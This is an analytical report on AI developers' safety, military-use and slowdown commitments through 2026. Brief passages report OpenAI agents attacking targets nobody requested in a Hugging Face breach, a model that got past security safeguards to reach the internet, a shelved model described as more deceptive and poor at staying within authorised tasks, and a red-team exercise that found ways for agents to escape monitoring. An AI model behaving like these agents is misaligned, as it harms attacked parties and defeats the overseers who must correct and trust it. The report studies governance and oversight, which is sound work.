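Anthropic reserved the right to change the policy. In 2023 it wrote that the framework would evolve, called the commitments its "current best guess", and required only that its board approve any change after consulting the trust. But it also wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting the tests. The only situation in which it said it might loosen the rules substantially was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI would help to stop. Nobody claims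 that such an emergency existed in February 2026. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that even the problem it was preparing for, careless rivals racing ahead while a responsible developer paused, had not yet arisen.

Anthropic also expressed hope for regulation in the original documents, but it never wrote that it would pause only if a law made others pause too. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, the company said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

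Karnofsky's earlier writing did allow for escape clauses. METR's introduction to such policies, which appeared a week after Anthropic's, recommended flexibility in case less careful companies rushed ahead. In 2024 Karnofsky suggested wording that would release a developer if a rival that had made no such commitment was close to building more capable models. He has therefore been consistent, as Thomas also says. But Anthropic's first policy contained no such clause. One of its footnotes allowed Anthropic to lower a model's safety level if society's defences improved, but not because other companies' models were equally dangerous. The policy also described the ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints".

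The critics have the better case on the 2023 text. A careful reader could have known that Anthropic might revise the policy, but had little reason to expect it to drop the pause over concern that rivals might not join in. The critics' case is weaker from October 2024, when Anthropic added a real escape clause. Even so, the May 2025 edition opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Thomas says that staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025, but that there was no single moment of decision. For about a year, Anthropic publicly described a firmer commitment than some of its staff expected to last.

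### Escape clauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added its own clause stating that it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | OpenAI, from April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers it | A reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe | A rival passing a danger threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards and at serious risk to the world | A rival with a high-risk system and no comparable safeguards |
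| What the company may do | Loosen its rules substantially | Lower its required safeguards | Adjust its required safeguards |
| What it must do in return | Consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as possible | Admit the overall risk, including its own share, and press the US government to regulate | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |

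OpenAI's clause is stricter in one respect, because it sets a minimum: OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, OpenAI required 80, and a rival released a similar model at 30. OpenAI could then lower its requirement to 31, but only if this didn't meaningfully increase the danger to the world. Anthropic's 2024 clause had no minimum and relied on the argument that its own model would add little risk. Several companies could each make that argument, and their models could together add a lot of risk.

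Anthropic's clause required more of the company politically. Anthropic would have had to tell the US government that AI, including its own, had become seriously dangerous, and to campaign for rules. That would be unpleasant for a company to announce, which may be why the clause looked like a last resort. Under both clauses, the developer decides whether a rival's behaviour meets the condition.

Anthropic never used its clause. Williams and Freund think that keeping the promise and then invoking the clause would have been worse than dropping the promise openly, because the company would have had a reason to understate its contribution to the risk. But Version 3.0 permits more than the clause did. The clause applied only when a rival was passing a threshold, or about to, without adequate protection, whereas Anthropic can now be the first to cross one if it has no clear lead.

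### What the reversal cost

The theory section described a developer that makes a promise, gains trust from it, and later openly withdraws it. Anthropic's case looks somewhat like this from the outside, although its staff seem mostly to have believed in the policy, and the company kept and improved the ASL-3 safeguards. How much withdrawing the promise hurt Anthropic depends on the audience.

Anthropic lost trust among people who follow AI safety closely. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit it wouldn't keep the promise, but argues that the company should still bear the consequences of breaking it. He now treats its new commitments only as statements of intent. Several of the critics he quotes recall being told in earlier years that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier, so this was their second disappointment.

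Some of this criticism seems to be a penalty for the broken promise itself. A reader who felt let down by Anthropic complained under Mowshowitz's post that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking safety promises than they punished OpenAI for not taking safety seriously. This is roughly the comparison proposed in the section on experiments. One comment is weak evidence, but if the pattern is general, developers have a reason not to promise much.

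Staff who commented publicly expressed more regret than opposition. Thomas described something like mourning for the spirit of the first version but called the new one a substantial improvement. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be. Employees who disagreed strongly had less reason to say so in public, so these statements may make the staff look more united than they were.

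There is little sign that Anthropic lost customers over the change to its policy. By late October 2026 it had filed to sell shares to the public, which would be unlikely if customers had left in large numbers. It might have grown even faster without the change, but most customers were presumably buying a capable model and had never read the policy. The safeguards that affected them also stayed the same.

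The effect on officials of Anthropic relaxing its promise to pause is hard to isolate because the company was in a dispute with the US Department of War at the same time. Department officials objected that the company was too firm, so they were unlikely to punish it for relaxing a different rule. California and New York had already passed laws that did not require developers to pause.

The reversal may matter more for future laws. Karnofsky believes that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz points out that this is an argument for making commitments, since legislators can't copy a practice that Anthropic, the leading example, has just abandoned. Karnofsky replies that no frontier company was going to pause alone anyway, and that regulators are better off knowing this. He seems right about the companies, but then a law requiring pauses would need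 support from somewhere other than industry practice.

Williams and Freund argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic later drafted a federal bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz judged the bill stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the existing proposal it was based on. He doubted that passing the draft would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

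Williams and Freund also worried that rivals would use the reversal as an excuse to weaken their own promises. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated from their promises to pause, as the previous section reported. But OpenAI added its clause ten months before Anthropic's reversal, so the reversal can't have caused that change. Anthropic's clause of October 2024 is a more plausible cause, because it came six months before OpenAI's and rests on a similar argument. Still, both companies could have taken the idea from METR, or reached it separately once they saw what they might lose by pausing.

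Shared competitive pressure explains the retreats at least as well as imitation does. Mowshowitz expects the reversal to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety, which is plausible but hard to observe. Anthropic's behaviour has been less predictable than its critics expected. In November 2026, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause, the company announced a delay in training its next model.

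## Case report: pledges on military use, 2018 to 2026

AI developers made promises about military use before they made promises to pause, and the best-known one began with a staff protest. Google had a contract on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and about a dozen employees later resigned over it. Google told staff on 1 June that it would not renew the contract, and published its AI Principles six days later.

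The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The staff had wanted Google to promise never to build any technology for warfare. Picking out vehicles in drone footage doesn't in itself injure anyone, so Google could arguably have taken on another project like Maven without breaking its word.

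The pledge did affect at least one negotiation. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it may have cited the principles only because they made the withdrawal look better. The Pentagon could still choose between Amazon and Microsoft, and other contractors continued working on Maven.

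### How the early limits disappeared

Google's largest rivals didn't copy the pledge. Microsoft said in the same month that it would keep supplying the US military, despite objections from some of its staff, and Amazon took a similar position. OpenAI did ban military use of its models, though it is unclear whether Google's pledge influenced that decision. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and TechRadar notes that the Pentagon could use it despite the ban through Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI's policies didn't cover.

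On 10 January 2024 OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or injure people. The company said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was helping the Pentagon's research agency to develop. By December it was working with the weapons company Anduril on defences against drones.

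On 4 February 2025, Google deleted its list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but no longer rule out weapons. Their argument for the change was about who else would build the technology, much like Anthropic's later argument against pausing alone. They didn't claim that AI weapons had turned out to be safer than Google feared in 2018.

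Five months later Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports from the contract records that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

### What Anthropic and the Department each wanted

Starting in 2024, Anthropic willingly supplied Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies, on terms that allowed offensive hacking operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the terms always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, and relies mostly on undisputed facts.

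In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

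Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He opposes mass domestic surveillance even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objects to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved, because today's AI isn't reliable enough. He accepts that such weapons may prove critical to national defence, and says Anthropic offered to help make them more reliable. Anthropic could therefore drop the limit on weapons once the technology improved, so it resembles an if-then commitment, unlike the limit on surveillance.

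The Department said it had no interest in using AI for either purpose, but it objected to a supplier having any say in the matter. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had discussed exceptions in December 2025 but had wanted the Department to call them for permission in real time. If his account is right, the officials' objection is understandable, because a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a software company's permission.

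Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record link these questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

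Anthropic had little power to enforce its limits. It could not see how the Department used Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the Department had installed it. The limits were contract terms, so they would have mattered mainly if the Department took its contracts seriously or if somebody leaked a breach.

### The deadline and the penalties

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic published the policy that dropped its promise to pause. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Department, other agencies and anyone affiliated with the Department. Or he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security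 requires. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

On 26 February Amodei publicly refused and offered to help the Department move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

| Threat or penalty | What officials did | Position in early December 2026 |
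| --- | --- | --- |
| Forcing Anthropic to supply Claude without limits | Hegseth threatened it on 24 February, then took the opposite course | Not used |
| Ending use of Claude by all federal agencies | Trump ordered it on 27 February | Blocked for the agencies that acted on it |
| Banning military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Hegseth announced it on 27 February | Blocked |
| Designation as a supply-chain risk under a law on national security systems | Hegseth signed it on 3 March | Set aside |
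| Exclusion from the Department's supply chain under a broader law of 2018 | Hegseth signed it on 3 March | In force |

The formal letter was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that the letter affected only their direct use of Claude in contracts with the Department. More than a hundred business customers were still worried enough to contact Anthropic about the measures, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

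Losing the Department's contract alone would have cost Anthropic little, since it was worth at most $100 million a year, roughly half a percent of the annual revenue that Gallagher estimated. But Anthropic told the court that the wider penalties, if they stood, would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Department, and would reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government didn't rebut these figures.

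### The terms OpenAI accepted

On the evening of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Department's classified network. Sam Altman said the Department agreed with OpenAI's principles on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026). OpenAI appeared to have obtained what the Department had just punished Anthropic for requesting.

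OpenAI's published contract language is weaker. It allows the Department to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. Neither company has released its full contract, as Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* points out, so this comparison relies on the public parts.

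| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Banned, even if legal | OpenAI calls it a red line, but the contract allows all lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons until AI is reliable enough | Banned where law or policy requires human control |
| How the company would detect a breach | It couldn't | Through classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |

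The difference matters most for surveillance, because much of what worries Amodei is already legal. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that the government can buy large amounts of commercial data and have AI analyse it, which might amount to mass surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* gives the example of an AI that reads every message in a large database and assigns each citizen a loyalty score, and reports finding nothing in OpenAI's contract that prevented this.

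In its defence, OpenAI argues partly that officials can't weaken its contract's limits by changing the rules later, because the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood when it signed. It also argues that companies relying mainly on usage policies have weaker protection than one that controls the technical safeguards, which is a fair criticism of Anthropic's arrangement. A looser rule with a working check could prevent more abuse than a strict rule that nobody can monitor, although a classifier can only enforce the rule the company gives it.

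How freely OpenAI can use those safeguards is in dispute. The Intercept (2026) obtained a version of OpenAI's contract that included a request for "minimal refusal rates", meaning a model that seldom declines an instruction. OpenAI says this was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. According to 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the reporting, a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The Department later said that no current contract with OpenAI contained the phrase.

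### Two courts and two explanations

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because two different laws were involved. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that her ruling still lets the Department choose another supplier, but doesn't let it use that choice to start a wider campaign against the company.

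The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., handled the broader 2018 law. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion, describing Anthropic's likely loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Department. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to do what the Department needs, whatever their motives. Anthropic can't reach into an installed model, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Department can't keep using old versions forever.

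Judge Henderson dissented. She thought the law targeted deception and subversion, and that Congress hadn't meant it to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Policy groups are divided too. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes for the America First Policy Institute that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is the Department's best argument, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic being hostile. It is a much stronger reason to choose another supplier than to tell contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic.

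Meanwhile, the Department had been replacing Claude. In May 2026, while the exclusion was in force, it made agreements with eight companies. Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" in every AI contract, so these agreements presumably include that term. As of September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

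On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

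### Whether publishing the limits helped Anthropic

Anthropic's public position may have made it a stronger negotiator in the dispute, because backing down would probably have hurt the company. Anthropic told the court that giving up the two limits would erode its founding purpose. It had also just withdrawn one well-known promise, and many of the people disappointed by that reversal would have noticed a second within days. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, so people outside the company also cared about these limits.

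Some evidence also suggests that the Department was still willing to deal. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin took this as a sign that officials would have been content to make a deal quietly after punishing the company in public. It is unclear which side had changed its position, and the talks produced no agreement.

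Schelling's house buyer, in the theory section, gained by binding himself because the seller had no better offer. Anthropic's refusal was believable, but the Department could buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the Department could choose from many vendors that had never raised such concerns.

Whatever leverage Anthropic had seems to have come from its models. In April, it briefed officials on its vulnerability-finding model Mythos, and Amodei had talks at the White House that the company called productive. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency began using Mythos at about the same time. The government would presumably have wanted Mythos whether or not Anthropic had published any limits.

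The other reading is that publicity turned a manageable contract dispute into a conflict and gave rivals an opportunity. Judge Lin's order contains the best evidence that publicity escalated the dispute. The private emails were respectful throughout, and nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute had reached the press. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic was engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The penalties came one day after Amodei's public refusal.

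The appeals court reached a different conclusion about the exclusion it reviewed, finding that the Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. The court also gave the refusal as the impetus in its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). If this is right, Anthropic would have lost the Department's business even if it had refused in private.

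Both courts could be largely right, because they were explaining different penalties. The refusal is enough to explain why the Department stopped buying Claude. Anger about public criticism better explains why housing regulators also had to stop using Claude and why Hegseth told contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, since the refusal doesn't account for either. Anthropic would probably have lost the contract even if it hadn't published its limits, but publishing them probably made the punishment broader.

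Anthropic and the Department both took public positions. Hegseth's January memorandum announced the "any lawful use" rule before Anthropic had publicly refused it, and in February he said the Department's position "will never waver". Amodei published an essay in January, months into the private talks, defending red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. By late February, compromising would have embarrassed both leaders.

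The evidence that publicity created an opening for rivals is weaker. According to documents The Intercept obtained, OpenAI and the government signed a paper accepting an expanded contract on 6 February, three weeks before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI disputes which text it accepted, but the two sides were evidently far along in negotiations by then. The Department had other suppliers available before Amodei published his refusal.

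OpenAI also published its red lines, and the Department didn't punish it. The most important difference is probably that OpenAI's contract defers to the law, whereas Anthropic wanted to forbid some things the law allows. OpenAI also presented its limits as something the Department already agreed with. A developer can apparently publish limits on military use and keep the customer, as long as those limits don't give the company the final say.

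### What remains of a shared limit

Developers' pledges still partly overlap. In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It says several other leading developers generally share them. Anthropic has stricter versions of the first two. Google's current principles do not specifically ban weapons or surveillance.

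There is little sign of a shared limit that would bind the Department beyond what the law requires. Hegseth's rule bars such limits from new contracts, and the only developer known to have insisted on one is excluded from the Department's supply chain. The surviving rule on autonomous weapons comes largely from the government. OpenAI's contract cites a Department directive of January 2023 that requires rigorous testing of AI in such systems. The Department can rewrite that directive. OpenAI claims its contract preserves the older standard, but this would matter only if OpenAI were willing to enforce it against a customer that has already excluded a supplier for insisting on a limit.

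## Case report: statements about slowing down, 2018 to 2026

A developer that slows down may fall behind its competitors, so companies have usually made their statements about slowing down conditional on what others do. The oldest is a clause in OpenAI's Charter of April 2018.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In the Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race that left too little time for safety. It therefore committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

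No public evidence shows that this promise ever changed a decision. The closest case was in November 2023, when OpenAI's board had just fired Altman and approached Amodei about running OpenAI and merging it with Anthropic. Amodei declined. The directors needed a new chief executive during a crisis, which is enough to explain the approach without the Charter.

A close race makes the clause easy to avoid. Suppose OpenAI thinks a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and that its own chance is 55%. The rival meets the suggested trigger, but OpenAI can reply that it might still build AGI first. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so such close races are normal. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the rival cares enough about safety.

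OpenAI would have to give up far more now than in 2018 to keep its promise to stop competing if a safety-conscious developer is closer to building AGI. In 2018 it was a nonprofit laboratory with no products to sell. By September 2026 it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Those investors presumably don't expect OpenAI to keep the promise.

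### From a wish in January to a plan in September

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would prefer a slower pace and would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Amodei also wished for more time but said rival countries were building the same technology about as fast. Neither man risked anything by saying this, because neither condition was close to being met. But the remarks suggest that both preferred a joint slowdown to the race, like the two labs in the theory section's coordination example.

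Amodei gave his reasons a few days later in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He thought democracies could slow down slightly if they denied those countries advanced chips and spent part of the resulting lead on building AI more carefully. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

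In June both companies looked to governments. OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal AI law, and Anthropic argued that the world had no tools for deliberately controlling the pace of AI. Anthropic had also said that a pause by one lab would change which lab was ahead without starting the missing wider deliberation. Stephen Downes quotes that passage in his commentary on Amodei's September essay.

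On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and a week later the employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, was released. Its 1,171 signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Amodei, so some of them would have had to carry out a slowdown. They made no commitments in the statement. They appealed to the US government because, they wrote, every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

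John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. A statement that requires nothing of its signers can do little more than that. Each company learns that senior people at its rivals also want a way to slow down, and that the rivals know this too. Schulman added that he wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

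On 12 September Amodei partly did so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wrote that two things had convinced him that AI developers must slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the breach, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

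Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would host embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. As of September, Anthropic had committed itself only to the first step and had not yet promised to slow its own development. Amodei also wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

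Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous model might behave. He compared trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

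Sam Altman replied the same day. He agreed about pacing, called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and promised that "we will do the same". The blogger Manton Reece reproduces the post in his own *Pacing the Frontier*. Elon Musk and Hassabis also agreed within hours. Altman's reply is the clearest case since 2018 of one developer's public commitment prompting a rival to match it, although he had particular reasons to offer something that month.

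### What the White House Accord kept

Seventeen days after the essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The table compares Amodei's proposals with the Accord's terms, as webindia123 reports them.

| Amodei's essay, 12 September | The Accord, 29 September |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluators have ongoing access like an employee's | Each company partners with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
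| Evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents | Auditors assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
| Evaluators also examine how the company trains its models | Companies monitor their own models during training and deployment |
| Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards | Companies meet regularly to draw up standards and best practices |
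| They also agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Nothing |
| Governments require other developers to take in evaluators | Laws may make sense "over time" |
| Democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments | Nothing |
| Nothing in the three steps | An internal team checks the controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees everything |

The Accord omitted employee-like access. An auditor who visited once a year and read what the company chose to provide could satisfy it, whereas the evaluators Amodei described would be in the building when the company made its decisions.

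The limits on speed disappeared, which is not very surprising given who had to agree. The seven signatories included Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers would need fewer of if they slowed down, and Trump, who vowed on the same day not to "stifle" the technology. The text's four layers of controls look more like ordinary corporate risk management than limits on speed. Banks, for instance, have long had some staff run a control, others check it, and auditors check both.

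Government enforcement remained only a possibility, but the companies committed to the measures whether or not a law ever requires them. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Amodei called the Accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as if little more remained to be done. In November Amodei wrote that the Accord had advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. That description is generous, because the text leaves out the access that embedded evaluation involves.

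### Whether the evaluators have started work

Anthropic's have. The position at OpenAI is less clear.

| Evaluator | Developer | What has happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff have worked inside the company since October and have published findings |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Partnership announced on 18 September, and at work by mid-October according to Anthropic |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | At work by mid-October according to Anthropic |
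| Hugging Face | Anthropic | Still in early discussions in mid-October |
| Not named in Altman's promise | OpenAI | No clear public sign that a permanent team has started |

OpenAI has given outsiders access for shorter periods. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how a researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, spent three weeks testing how well the company monitored its own agents. They had deep access and found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. Testers can find serious problems in three weeks, but they aren't there when the company makes its next decision. The outside auditors that OpenAI has agreed to hire are due by 31 December.

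The METR staff at Anthropic have desks, company equipment, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require them to remove sensitive information. The categories are fixed in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, the trend Amodei gave as his first reason for slowing down. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...".

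That is a reasonable motive for a company that wants the industry to slow down, since publishing a faster way to do research would speed it up. But a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason, and readers can't tell which motive is the real one because Anthropic removed the information that would settle it. METR did negotiate the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether they affected its findings. It also published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

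The arrangement has also produced a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Under the old system, Anthropic alone judged whether its models had crossed its thresholds. This time, an outside organisation saw a private version of the report and other internal data, and published its own conclusion. METR's finding doesn't oblige Anthropic to act, but critics of the company can now cite it.

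Accenture, a consulting firm, raises a more obvious problem of independence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic itself pays for the evaluation and concedes that pooled or government money would be better.

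A month later, Anthropic set out what it wants from evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). They should be expert, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and be financially and operationally independent of Anthropic. A firm that Anthropic pays, and that relies heavily on Anthropic's product, seems unlikely to fully meet the last condition. A large consulting firm could survive losing the contract, but the executives responsible for it would presumably want to keep it.

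### What the delays cost

OpenAI slowed down before Anthropic did. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Late that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

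These were real sacrifices, but even a careless company might have made them. Two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI would have faced angry customers and probably lawsuits if it had released a model it knew was worse at staying within bounds. Shelving the model is better evidence that OpenAI's internal standards can stop a product than that the company would slow down for the industry's sake.

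On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model until at least January to improve security and alignment, while continuing smaller-scale research. This delay is a purer test because Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

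As discussed in the theory section, a costly signal works if a company with worse intentions would lose too much by doing the same thing. Suppose a developer gains 5 points of trust by being seen to delay, but loses 6 points in the race by going six weeks without pretraining. A careful developer also gains 3 points from the extra time because it has security problems it wants to fix, so it comes out 2 points ahead. A careless developer has no use for the time and ends up 1 point behind. Only the careful developer delays, so the signal works.

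Now suppose the delay actually reduces a developer's gain by 2 points, because its computers and staff had plenty of other useful work to do until January. The careful developer gains 6 points and the careless one gains 3, so both would announce a delay and outsiders would learn nothing from the announcement. Whether a delay is informative therefore depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done with those six weeks, as the sceptical commenter quoted in the first section asked. Embedded evaluators could find out, which may be the best argument for admitting them before promising to slow down. Amodei calls them the key step in verifying any commitment about pace.

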